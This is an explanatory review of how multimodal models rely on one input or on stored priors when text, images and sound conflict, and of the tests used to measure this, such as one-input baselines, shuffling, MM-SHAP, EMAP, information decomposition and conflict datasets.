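# Shortcut learning and reliance on dominant priors in multimodal models when their inputs conflict

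## What a single-modality shortcut is

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text, images, audio or video, and produces one answer from them. On ordinary data the inputs mostly agree, so a model can score well while relying on only one of them, or on general knowledge from training, and this fault becomes visible when the inputs disagree.

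Sarcasm is a common example. In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a video clip whose speaker says "there's no place I would rather be than here" and means the opposite. They asked several models whether the speaker's sentiment was positive or negative. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, was right when given only the muted video, but switched to the wrong answer when the researchers added the transcript. Since the muted video had been enough, an inability to interpret the images cannot explain the error. In another clip, a beaming child announces that grandpa has come to scold the child's father, and the models again gave the sentiment of the words rather than that of the face.

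### How the models are built

*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the three parts of a typical vision-language model. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. A projector, usually a small network, maps those vectors into the space the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the projected vectors, called visual tokens, together with the text and writes the answer.

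The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model family from Alibaba whose standard image encoder has about 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and whose largest language model has 235 billion. The projector, a two-layer network, compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token. The Qwen team started with an existing encoder and an existing language model, and trained only the projector for the first 67 billion tokens. They then trained all the parts together on roughly 2.1 trillion more tokens, some of them plain text.

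The language model starts with a large advantage over the components for images and sound. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias* that language models have mature designs and industrial-scale pretraining, while the other components may lack training data on the same scale.

Some newer models do not follow this order. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, call the traditional recipe "late fusion" because images enter after the language model has finished training. They contrast it with "early fusion", which mixes images and text from the first step. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists several recent systems that take in visual data during base training, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Kimi K3's developers trained its image encoder from scratch by next-token prediction.

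In *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sort older multimodal models by where they combine text and images. Single-stream models such as UNITER feed features from both into one shared network from the start. Sim and colleagues call this design "early fusion", so the phrase can refer to a place in the network as well as a time in training. Dual-stream models such as ViLBERT process each input separately, then join the results in a dedicated module. CLIP and its relatives encode images and text separately and learn to place matching pairs close together, without ever fusing them. Large vision-language models have mostly dropped the dedicated module and leave the combining to the language model.

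### Shortcuts, priors and conflicts

The standard definition of a shortcut, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), is a decision rule that does well on ordinary benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. In their account, only some of the rules a network could compute fit the training examples. A smaller group also works on new examples from the same source, which is all that a normal test checks. Some rules in that group keep working when the data change in a systematic way, and the rest are shortcuts.

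In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the position and ignored the shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the network could not have learned from them which one its makers wanted. A rule is therefore a shortcut only relative to what people intend the network to learn. People usually have a firm intention, which in this case is that the network should recognize a star in any corner.

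A single-modality shortcut is a rule of this kind that uses a cue from only one input on a task that requires more than one. The task requirement matters because ignoring an input is sometimes correct. Sim and colleagues cite an annotation study on classifying Japanese Wikipedia pages in which people found the images distracting and misleading, so a text-only rule is not a fault on that task.

A model can also bypass its inputs and rely on its prior, the answer it would give without the evidence. This prior may come from knowledge of the world or from the statistics of its training data. For example, "yellow" is a good guess for the colour of a banana even without a picture. Priors can be cruder than this. Sim and colleagues report a study of counting in which a model answered "two" 51% of the time.

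Two kinds of disagreement follow from this. In an input conflict, two inputs support different answers, as the words and the face do in the sarcastic clip. In a knowledge conflict, an input supports a different answer from the model's prior. Researchers usually create a knowledge conflict with a counterfactual image, one made to contradict common knowledge, such as a picture of a blue strawberry. Calling that strawberry red is a prior override. Text can also create a knowledge conflict. The experiments in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) give models evidence that contradicts what they learned in training, sometimes as text and sometimes as a picture with the same content.

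Relying on a caption is easy to confuse with relying on a prior. If a picture of a blue strawberry has the caption "a red strawberry", both the caption and the prior that strawberries are red point to the answer "red". If the model answers "red", we can't tell from that answer alone whether it relied on the caption or the prior.

When a model's inputs disagree, the dominant modality is the one whose suggested answer the model tends to give. Modality preference is how often, or how strongly, the model favours that modality. Both can vary between datasets. In *Grounding on Request* (2026), all three models tested favoured the text on one set of conflicting images and captions, but the two Qwen models favoured the image on two other sets. A claim that "text dominates" therefore needs to specify the model and dataset.

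### How evidence is spread over two inputs

Whether a one-input rule can succeed at all depends on where the data put the evidence. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, measure this with partial information decomposition, a method from information theory. Call the two inputs X₁ and X₂ and the right answer Y. The mutual information I(X₁, X₂; Y) is the amount, in bits, that the two inputs together reveal about the answer. The method splits it into four parts, none of them negative:

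I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundancy, the information that both inputs carry, as when a cheerful sentence comes with a cheerful face. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to each input. S is synergy, the information available only from the two inputs together. An example of pure synergy is predicting whether two coin flips differ. Either coin alone gives no information about the answer, but both together determine it, so R and both U terms are zero and S is one bit. If the question is instead whether both coins came up heads, there are 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy.

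To separate redundancy, uniqueness and synergy, Liang and colleagues consider every joint distribution that keeps each input's own relation to the answer but lets the pairing of the two inputs vary. Redundancy and uniqueness depend only on those separate relations. Synergy is the true total information about the answer minus the smallest total that any such re-pairing allows, so it is the only part that depends on which face went with which words.

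On its own, an input X₁ provides only the information about Y that it shares with the other input (R) and the information unique to it (U₁). *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) states this as the identity I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁. However long it is trained, a rule that uses only X₁ cannot access the other input's unique information (U₂) or the information available only from both inputs together (S).

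The estimates for real datasets differ widely. For CMU-MOSEI, a large collection of videos labelled for sentiment, Liang and colleagues put redundancy at 0.26 bits, the part unique to language at 0.49, the part unique to the other input at 0.03 and synergy at 0.04. By those figures, language alone carries 0.75 of the 0.82 bits available, about nine tenths, so a model trained on such data loses little by ignoring the other input. In MUStARD, a set of sarcastic and sincere clips, synergy is the largest part, at 0.30 of 0.46 bits. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the contradiction between what people say and how they say it. The MUStARD estimate is less well supported than the CMU-MOSEI one, since human raters gave language alone about as much weight as the combination and hardly agreed with one another.

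Models also capture synergy the least. Across ten fusion model designs, Liang and colleagues found that predictions had an average redundancy of 0.41 and an average synergy of 0.21.

The same arithmetic can describe a model's habits if Y stands for the model's answer instead of the correct one. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applied it this way to 26 vision-language models. Some families, including InternVL and Qwen-VL, showed relatively high synergy, while others, such as Gemma 3, relied more on information unique to language. These results are correlational, and Xiu and colleagues had to approximate a missing input by replacing it with noise.

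### Why average accuracy hides the fault

Suppose 100 clips each have a sentiment label. In 95 of them, the words match the label. In the other five, the words are misleading and the face gives the right answer. A rule that uses only the words scores 95% overall but gets all five misleading clips wrong.

Now take a second rule that uses both words and face. It gets five of the easy clips wrong but all five of the misleading ones right. Both rules therefore score 95%, even though the first fails on every sarcastic speaker. Overall accuracy is (1 − c) times the accuracy on agreeing clips plus c times the accuracy on conflicting clips, where c is the share of clips that conflict. When c is 0.05, failing on every conflicting clip lowers overall accuracy by at most five points.

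Wang and colleagues sorted test clips from CMU-MOSEI by what the words, voice and face each suggested. All three matched the label in 1,669 clips. In another 20, the words were clearly misleading but the voice or the face was clearly right. Their fusion model, a small language model that receives all three inputs as precomputed features, got 97.8% of the first group right and 16.7% of the second. Its accuracy across both groups combined was about 97%. With the text removed, the same model got 86.7% of the 20 conflicting clips right, so the other inputs held usable evidence.

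Twenty clips is a very small sample, and other models sorted this dataset's clips into agreeing and conflicting. CH-SIMSv2, a Chinese dataset in which people labelled each modality separately, provides a more reliable check. The fusion model scored 93.7% on its 457 agreeing clips and 59.4% on its 73 conflicting ones. Without text, the model scored 83.1% on the conflicting clips. The gap is smaller than on the previous dataset, but in the same direction.

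A common safeguard is to measure the single-modality baseline, the score a model reaches when given only one input, such as the question without the image. In the example of the 100 clips, the baseline for the words would be 95%, which would show that the test can hardly detect whether a model uses the face.

### Overlapping names

The literature has no settled name for this behaviour. Sim and colleagues use "modality collapse" when a model fails to use one input and "modality dominance" when it relies only on the other. They treat it as a sign of collapse when a one-input model scores about as well as a multimodal one, a comparison made on ordinary test data without conflicting inputs. Zheng and colleagues use "modality bias" and describe it as a ratio between the contributions of the dominant and the neglected input, though they intend the ratio as an illustration and not as something to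 calculate. The term "prior dominance" emphasises stored knowledge. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026), which uses humour and sarcasm data, adds the term "strong-modality collapse". Wang and colleagues use "dominant-modality collapse" in a narrower sense, to mean that a model's internal state moves closer, in the late layers, to the state that the text alone would produce.

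These names do not separate a learned rule from a pattern of answers or an internal process, though a model can show one without the others. It is safer to use "shortcut" for the rule, "modality preference" for the pattern of answers when inputs conflict, and "prior override" for answers that follow stored knowledge when it contradicts an input. "Collapse" is best used only when discussing papers that use the term, as those papers define it.

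### Four accounts

Researchers explain the behaviour in four main ways. The first is that shortcuts come from the data and joint training, because the network learns whichever input predicts the label most easily and the others then get too little training to catch up. The second is that language dominates because the language model was trained first and on far more text, so words and word-based knowledge override what the other inputs show. The third is that models weight each source by its reliability. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) supports this with the finding that blurring an image moves answers toward the text, while corrupting the text moves them toward the image. The fourth is that models have no fixed preference. Evidence for this view includes a result in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, where 8 of 13 models switched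 which input they favoured on one dataset when the text and the image swapped places in the input.

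## Tests that remove or scramble one input

Choosing between these accounts requires measuring how much a model uses each input. In the simplest tests, which need no conflicting examples, researchers take an ordinary test set, remove or replace one input, and see how the answers change. The weakest of these tests shows only that one input is enough to answer a dataset's questions, while stronger ones measure how a particular model combines its inputs.

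### Baselines with one input

A single-modality baseline can come from a separate model trained on only one input, which tests the dataset, or from a trained multimodal model run with one input missing, which tests that model on that dataset.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from the training questions in ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays, and trained a small text-only language model on them. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base language model came out a year before the dataset, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions. The wording of the questions and options must therefore contain strong clues to the answers. The result doesn't show how the multimodal models reached their own answers.

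Text alone is less sufficient on some sets of X-ray questions. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) also reports text-only models that match the accuracy of multimodal ones, but only models that used the image performed as well as radiologists.

A stricter control leaves only the question and the answer options, or the options alone. It detects datasets whose right answers look different from the wrong ones. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, found that in SocialIQ, a set of questions about social situations in videos, whether an answer was right often correlated with how positive or negative it sounded.

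*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran both controls on 14 models that accept text, sound, and pictures or video. Human annotators had checked all 273 questions, which came from three existing datasets. The models scored 64% to 84% with every input present, 28% to 38% with only the question and options, and 34% to 48% with the question, options and accompanying text.

Kang and colleagues define the text-only gap as text-only accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy with only the question and options is a stricter baseline than random guessing, because it already includes anything the options give away. Compared with that baseline, the text raised accuracy by up to 18 points, but lowered it by 4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A high text-only score did not go with a high overall score. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had the highest text-only score, 47.8%, and reached 68.4%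 when the picture and sound were added. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 40.8% to 84.2%, a gain about twice as large.

When inputs were left out one at a time, removing the text lowered accuracy the most in 11 of the same 14 models, and removing the sound lowered it the least in all 14.

### Answering as if an image were there

A model asked about a missing image should say that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without an image or further instructions to models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions commonly used in benchmark evaluations, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

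Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for a model's description of an image it never received. Mirages can do harm in medicine when an image fails to upload. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind, without providing any images. Its answers leaned heavily towards disease, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the common diagnoses.

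They then tested four models on six benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. These ratios are not corrected for guessing, which matters a lot on some of the benchmarks. Their version of VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, has only yes/no questions, so a model that scores 75% with the images would keep two thirds of that accuracy by guessing at random.

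The result also depends on whether the model is told that the image is missing. Benchmark makers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that it is missing and asking for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model, using GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. Accuracy was lower on all three when the model was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions in 30 subjects, leaving the image out without saying so gave the higher score in 23 subjects and the lower score in five. A benchmark that passes the guessing test may therefore still be answerable from text. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in a different mode when it treats an image as present. They tested only one model and did not examine its internals, so the instruction to guess may instead have made its answers more careless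 or more cautious.

The proposed remedy, B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. Lucky guesses could also account for a good part of this, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions.

On the questions that remained in the cleaned MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% with the images restored, down from 76.0% before the cleaning. It had failed all of these questions without the images, so the images must have supplied many of the answers. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, its score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter keeps only questions that all three models got wrong from the text alone, so a model that still followed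 the text would score below chance. GPT-5.1 may have done this, but with only 240 questions left, the shortfall could be luck.

### Shuffled inputs and the perceptual score

A missing or blank image is an unusual input, and a model's response to it may have little to do with how it treats real pictures. In *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer to swap in an image from another example, so that the model gets a normal picture and a normal question that don't belong together.

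The perceptual score, from Gat and colleagues, turns the swap into a number. For a modality M it is

P(M) = (A − A′) / Z

A is the model's accuracy with all inputs intact. A′ is its average accuracy when M comes from a randomly chosen test example and the other inputs stay the same. Gat and colleagues offer two choices for the divisor Z. For comparing models on one task, Z is A. For comparing tasks, Z is 1 minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

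The choice of divisor can change the score a great deal. Suppose a model judges sentiment from the face alone and is always right, on a set where 90% of the clips are positive. Shuffling the faces gives a positive clip another positive face 90% of the time, so accuracy falls by only 18 points, to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), even though the model uses nothing but the face. Dividing that drop by the model's original accuracy gives a score of 0.18. Dividing it by 10 points, the most a model could gain over always answering "positive", gives 1.8. With equal numbers of positive and negative clips, the scores would be 0.5 and 1.

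*SHAPE* (2022) points out that shuffling an input breaks its link to the other input as well as its link to the right answer. A drop in accuracy therefore reflects both the lost information and the model's trouble with pairs that don't match. *SHAPE* separates these effects by swapping inputs within a class and between classes. For example, giving a positive clip the face from another positive clip keeps the information about the label and breaks only the match.

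Gat and colleagues applied their score to models for visual question answering and visual dialogue, and found that newer, more accurate models tended to rely less on the image than earlier ones. The gains in accuracy came increasingly from the text. These models predate today's vision-language models, but the finding shows why a rising score on a visual benchmark is poor evidence of better vision.

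### An audit of 23 benchmarks

Madaan and colleagues applied the same idea to 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. They ran each benchmark with the inputs correctly paired, with the image shuffled, with the question shuffled, and with both shuffled. The last condition gives the chance level. They took a majority vote among three models from the Cambrian-1 family, with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters, so that the results would not depend on the quirks of a single model.

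The benchmarks differ greatly in which input they reward, as three of them show (accuracy in %):

| Benchmark | Correctly paired | Text only | Image only | Both shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is this object in the picture?) | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 77 | 61 | 30 | 26 |
| MMBench, Chinese version (general abilities) | 80 | 34 | 70 | 28 |

Only four of the 23 benchmarks, including POPE, kept scores near chance both with only the image and with only the question. POPE asks some questions whose answer is yes and some whose answer is no about the same image, so neither the image nor the question alone determines the answer.

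Several benchmarks designed to rule out text shortcuts, including MMMU-Pro and MM-Star, turned out to have image-only shortcuts. Madaan and colleagues conclude that such efforts have replaced one shortcut with another. However, some of the image-only scores do not prove that models ignore sensible questions, because the answer options can reveal what the original question was. In one example from Madaan and colleagues, the picture shows two creatures and the options are kinds of ecological relationship, but the original question has been replaced with one about where a giraffe is. The model still picks "symbiotic", and a person who saw the same picture and options might well do the same.

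An average score can also hide shortcuts within a benchmark. On questions about photographs from the COCO collection, the text-only score was close to chance overall, but it was 54% on relative-location questions (chance was 32%) and 4% on counting questions (chance was 22%).

The larger and newer models scored higher even when one input was missing or wrong. On AI2D, text-only accuracy rose from 56% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 64% for the 34-billion-parameter one, while normal accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. On the Chinese MMBench, Qwen3-VL, released in late 2025, scored higher than the older Cambrian model of the same size, both with the right question (88% against 76%) and with the wrong one (75% against 68%).

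Kang and colleagues argue that removing an input altogether changes the task too much, and they also damaged inputs by dropping or shuffling words, adding noise to pictures and muting stretches of sound. Unexpectedly, when the picture was very noisy, all 14 models did worse with lightly damaged text than with heavily damaged text, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. Models may rely on the text when it still looks usable and on the picture when it doesn't, but Kang and colleagues note that the scores alone cannot establish this.

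### Shares of influence: MM-SHAP

All the tests so far measure accuracy, and Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) argue in *MM-SHAP* that this is the wrong thing to measure. A model can examine an image but misread it, and so answer wrongly both with and without it. Removing the image then doesn't change accuracy, so the image appears unused. The problem is worse when the task is to judge whether a caption fits a picture. If a photograph of a dog has a caption about a cat, the right answer is "no match", and it will almost always still be "no match" if the photograph is replaced with a random one. A model that carefully compares the picture and caption therefore loses no accuracy, and the test measures no contribution from the image.

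They also point out that earlier studies contradict each other. Gat and colleagues found that text mattered more than images, while another group, which deleted parts of each input, found the reverse. The two studies had only one model in common.

MM-SHAP measures influence on the model's output, whether or not that output is right. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players here are tokens, the pieces of text and patches of image that the model receives. The Shapley value of token j is

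φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S) ]

S runs over every set of tokens that leaves out j, n is the number of tokens, and val(S) is the model's output when given only the tokens in S. The second bracket is the change in output from adding token j to S. The first bracket weights the sets so that φⱼ is the average change over every order in which the tokens could be added. The number of sets doubles with each extra token, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the average from a random sample.

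They then add up the absolute values separately for the text tokens (Φ_T) and the image patches (Φ_I). The text share is Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I), and the image share is the rest. With absolute values, a token that lowers the output counts as much as one that raises it.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested six older vision-language models and found no dominant modality common to all of them. On this measure, CLIP used the image and text about equally, LXMERT relied more on the image, and the four versions of ALBEF relied more on the text.

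MM-SHAP hides image patches by setting their pixels to zero, which produces the kind of unnatural picture that Madaan and colleagues wanted to avoid. Its shares also don't show whether the model combines its inputs. Suppose one model outputs 1 when it has both text and image and 0 otherwise, while a second model's output rises by one half for each input it has, whether or not it has the other input. Each input gets a Shapley value of one half in both models, so MM-SHAP reports an even split for both, although only the first needs the two inputs together.

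### Removing the interaction: EMAP

In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) introduced a test of whether a model uses interactions between its inputs. The test, empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), keeps what each input contributes separately to the model's predictions and removes whatever depends on the combination.

Let f(t, v) be the score a model gives to an answer for text t and image v. A model is additive if that score is a sum of one part that depends only on the text and another that depends only on the image. For a test set of N pairs, EMAP runs the model on every text with every image and computes, for pair i,

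f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ f(tᵢ, vⱼ) + (1/N) Σⱼ f(tⱼ, vᵢ) − (1/N²) Σⱼ Σₖ f(tⱼ, vₖ)

The first term is this text's average score over all the images, and the second is this image's average score over all the texts. Both include the overall average, so the third term subtracts it once. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function comes closer to the original model, measured by squared error over all the pairings. If accuracy falls when f̂ replaces f, the model was using the interaction between text and image to get answers right.

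Take a model that detects sarcasm by checking whether words and face disagree. This is an exclusive-or task, in which the answer is yes when exactly one of two things is true. The model's score for "sarcastic" is +1 when they disagree and −1 when they agree:

| | Smiling face | Frowning face | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful words | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Gloomy words | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Column average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

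The overall average is also 0, so EMAP gives 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 in every cell and preserves none of the model's ability.

Now take a model that scores how happy the speaker is. It starts from 1, adds or subtracts 3 for the words, and adds or subtracts 1 for the face:

| | Smiling face | Frowning face | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful words | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Gloomy words | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Column average | 2 | 0 | 1 |

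For cheerful words and a smiling face, EMAP gives 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. For gloomy words and a smiling face, it gives −2 + 2 − 1 = −1. The other two cells also keep their original values, so EMAP leaves all of the model's outputs unchanged.

In the second table, the words alone determine whether the score is above or below zero. EMAP would also leave the score unchanged if the model ignored the face completely. An unchanged score therefore rules out useful interaction between the inputs, but identifying which input the model relied on requires MM-SHAP or a shuffling test.

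Hessel and Lee first checked their method on tasks that should require interaction. On VQA 2.0, whose makers balanced the images to weaken text shortcuts, EMAP cut the LXMERT model's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%. On GQA, which is also balanced, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 41.0%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored only 23.4% and 18.1%, so a good deal of the accuracy did not depend on interaction.

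They then tested seven tasks built from social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. In six of them, using EMAP to remove a model's interactions made practically no difference to its score. On one set of tweets, a model capable of interaction scored 80.9%, and still scored 80.7% after EMAP. A simple additive model scored 76.1%, so almost all of the stronger model's advantage came from something other than interactions. Comparing the two models without EMAP would have led to the wrong conclusion that interactions explained the gap.

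EMAP requires a lot of compute, since 500 examples take 250,000 runs of the model. It also needs a score for each possible answer, which makes it awkward to use with models that write free text. Most of the pairs it feeds to the model are mismatched, so the concern in *SHAPE* about unnatural combinations applies too.

### What partial information decomposition adds

*Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of information theory in multimodal learning, presents partial information decomposition as the tool for finding out what kind of relationship between the inputs prediction depends on.

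Baselines cannot isolate redundancy (R), the unique parts (U₁ and U₂) or synergy (S). The text alone gives R + U₁, the image alone gives R + U₂, and both together give R + U₁ + U₂ + S, which leaves three measurements for four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third gives only S − R, the difference between synergy and redundancy. For the CMU-MOSEI sentiment videos, the estimates by Liang and colleagues put that difference at −0.22 bits, but redundancy of 0.22 bits and no synergy would give the same result. The decomposition therefore needs its extra step, the comparison with re-paired inputs, to estimate synergy and redundancy separately.

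Synergy is also broader than the interaction that EMAP removes. In the earlier example of whether two coins both came up heads, half a bit of the information is synergy. If a model outputs 1 for two heads and 0 otherwise, EMAP turns these outputs into 0.75 for two heads, 0.25 for one and −0.25 for none. A cut-off at 0.5 still gives the right answer every time, so EMAP shows no loss of accuracy. Hessel and Lee found that an additive model can reproduce all but two of the 16 possible yes/no rules for two yes/no inputs, the exceptions being exclusive-or and its opposite. But with three yes/no features in each input, none of more than five million randomly generated rules had an exact additive fit.

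Getting this extra detail requires researchers to estimate the quantities, because text and images have far too many possible values for anyone to count how often each combination occurs. Wen and colleagues list reliable estimation at this scale as an open problem, along with the rapid growth in the number of terms when there are more than two inputs.

### When the image is present

A high text-only score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that the model takes it when it has the image. For example, if a model is asked the colour of a banana and the photograph shows a yellow one, it will answer "yellow" whether it uses the photograph or relies on its prior. In either case, it will give the same answer if the photograph is missing. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and say they do not claim that models never use images.

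The X-ray audit *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* tests more directly whether a model uses the scan, by covering part of it rather than removing it. If the model depends on the scan, covering the relevant region should affect its answer more than covering another region.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the shortcut inside the model while the image was present. They had another model reword each question four times, then compared the responses to each version with and without the image. They labelled a response given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words when the image was removed, and as not mirage-like if it then replied that it could not answer. Some questions produced both kinds of response depending on the wording, which gave matched pairs with the same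 image and almost the same question.

They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell the two kinds apart. On radiology questions, a probe that saw one response at a time was right 75% of the time for a small model, Ovis2.5-2B, and 72% for a larger one from the Qwen family. A probe that used the difference between the two matched responses reached 97% and 96%. The single-response probes were less accurate on two sets of expert multiple-choice questions, at 57% to 68%.

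Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In the first, the model answers from the text alone. In the second, it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from that. Cleaning a dataset's text could remove the first kind but not the second. They present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it by intervening on the model.

Their labels also have the same problem as the yellow banana example, where the image and the prior support the same answer. A model that reads a scan correctly may give the same answer, in nearly the same words, as it would without the scan, and the method would count that as a mirage. A test can distinguish a correct reading from a mirage only if the image supports a different answer from the text or the prior.

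## Tests in which the inputs disagree

A conflict test gives a model two sources that support different answers to the same question, and records which answer the model gives. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, define a conflict by the model's own answers. They ask a question Q once with only the image I and once with only the text T, and treat the item as a conflict if the model M answers differently:

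M(Q, I) ≠ M(Q, T)

One test item pairs a picture of a red square with text saying that the square has the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings, which are blue. The test is whether the model answers "red" or "blue" when given both.

The runs with one source also show whether the model can read each source, so a failure to identify the colour isn't mistaken for a preference for text. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) adds a run in which the image and the text agree. All four models did well on the agreeing pairs and on each source alone, so a general difficulty with two inputs doesn't explain their behaviour under conflict.

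Some conflict tests have no right answer. If a picture shows a square, the text describes a different shape, and the model isn't told which to trust, the test measures the model's preference, not its accuracy. But when the question is what a picture shows, or how a sarcastic speaker feels, there is a right answer, and a model that follows the misleading source makes an error.

### An image against a passage

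*Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a typical test of input conflict, a dataset called MC² with 2,000 items based on photographs and questions from an existing collection. For each question, language models wrote a wrong answer and a passage that supports it but otherwise fits the scene. The researchers kept the items that several weak vision-language models could understand. Three people then checked that each passage contradicted its photograph and that the photograph and the passage led to different answers. All the models in the study scored above 95% when given only the photograph or only the passage.

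Each question offers two answers. Some models favour an option because of its position, so the researchers asked every question twice, once with the options in each order, and discarded the item if the model's answer changed.

### The text-following ratio

The usual score for such a test is the text-following ratio, the share of answers that agree with the text among all answers that agree with either source:

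text-following ratio = N(text) / [N(text) + N(image)]

Here is an invented set of six answers:

| Question | Photograph | Passage | Model's answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the car? | blue | red | red | text |
| How many dogs are there? | two | three | three | text |
| What animal is on the sofa? | cat | rabbit | cat | image |
| What sport is this? | tennis | badminton | badminton | text |
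| What is the weather like? | rainy | sunny | "The photo and the passage disagree." | other |
| What is on the table? | a lamp | a vase | a book | other |

Three answers follow the text and one follows the image, so the ratio is 3/4, or 0.75. The calculation excludes the two remaining answers.

One of those two answers points out the contradiction, which may be the most useful answer in the table. A model that pointed out the contradiction on 96 of 100 items, followed the text on three and followed the image on one would also have a ratio of 0.75, so the ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers followed neither source. *Tri-PvP* (2026), a test with conflicting images, sounds and text, has separate scores for mentioning the conflict, listing what all three sources contain without choosing, and declining to choose because the model is unsure.

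*Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) instead uses all conflict items as the denominator. Its modality selection rate is the share of these items on which the model follows a given source, and a rate above one divided by the number of sources counts as a preference. With two sources, the threshold is 1/2. The rate for text in the table above is 3/6, so this measure shows no preference for text, although the other measure shows a strong one for the same six answers.

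Neither measure accounts for the quality of the evidence. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* points out that most conflict tests use only clean text and images, so a model that follows the text 80% of the time might stop doing so if the text were garbled. Checking that the model can read each source does not solve this because, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue, a model can answer correctly from each source and still be much more confident about one.

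### An image against stored knowledge

One source of counterfactual images for tests of knowledge conflict is WHOOPS!, a collection of 500 implausible scenes introduced in *Breaking Common Sense* (2023).

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned these scenes into a set of sentences for a model to complete, called WHOOPS-AHA. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and its sentence is "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. Ortu and colleagues dropped the items on which a model ranked the picture's answer above the commonsense one without seeing the picture, which left 436 items for LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma 3. With the pictures, LLaVA-NeXT still ranked the commonsense answer higher on 27% of its items, and Gemma 3 did so on 24%.

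Simpler pictures make it easier to control what changes. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built the Visual CounterFact dataset for *Pixels Versus Priors*. They collected photographs of objects with a well-known colour and changed only the object's hue, keeping its texture and shading. This gave 575 pictures, such as a blue strawberry. They also resized objects to make 877 pictures with the wrong relative sizes, such as a fly larger than a strawberry.

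Each picture came with two questions, and the correct answer depended on the wording. If the picture showed a blue strawberry, the answer to "What color is this strawberry?" was blue, but the answer to "What color are most strawberries?" was still red. With the recoloured pictures, Qwen2-VL answered 84% of the "this" questions correctly but only 47% of the "most" questions. With ordinary pictures, it answered 87% of the "most" questions correctly. The models' mistakes on "this" questions were mostly between close shades, such as gold and orange, so few were cases of the prior overriding the picture. In this experiment, the models more often made the opposite mistake of following the picture when the question was about the object in general.

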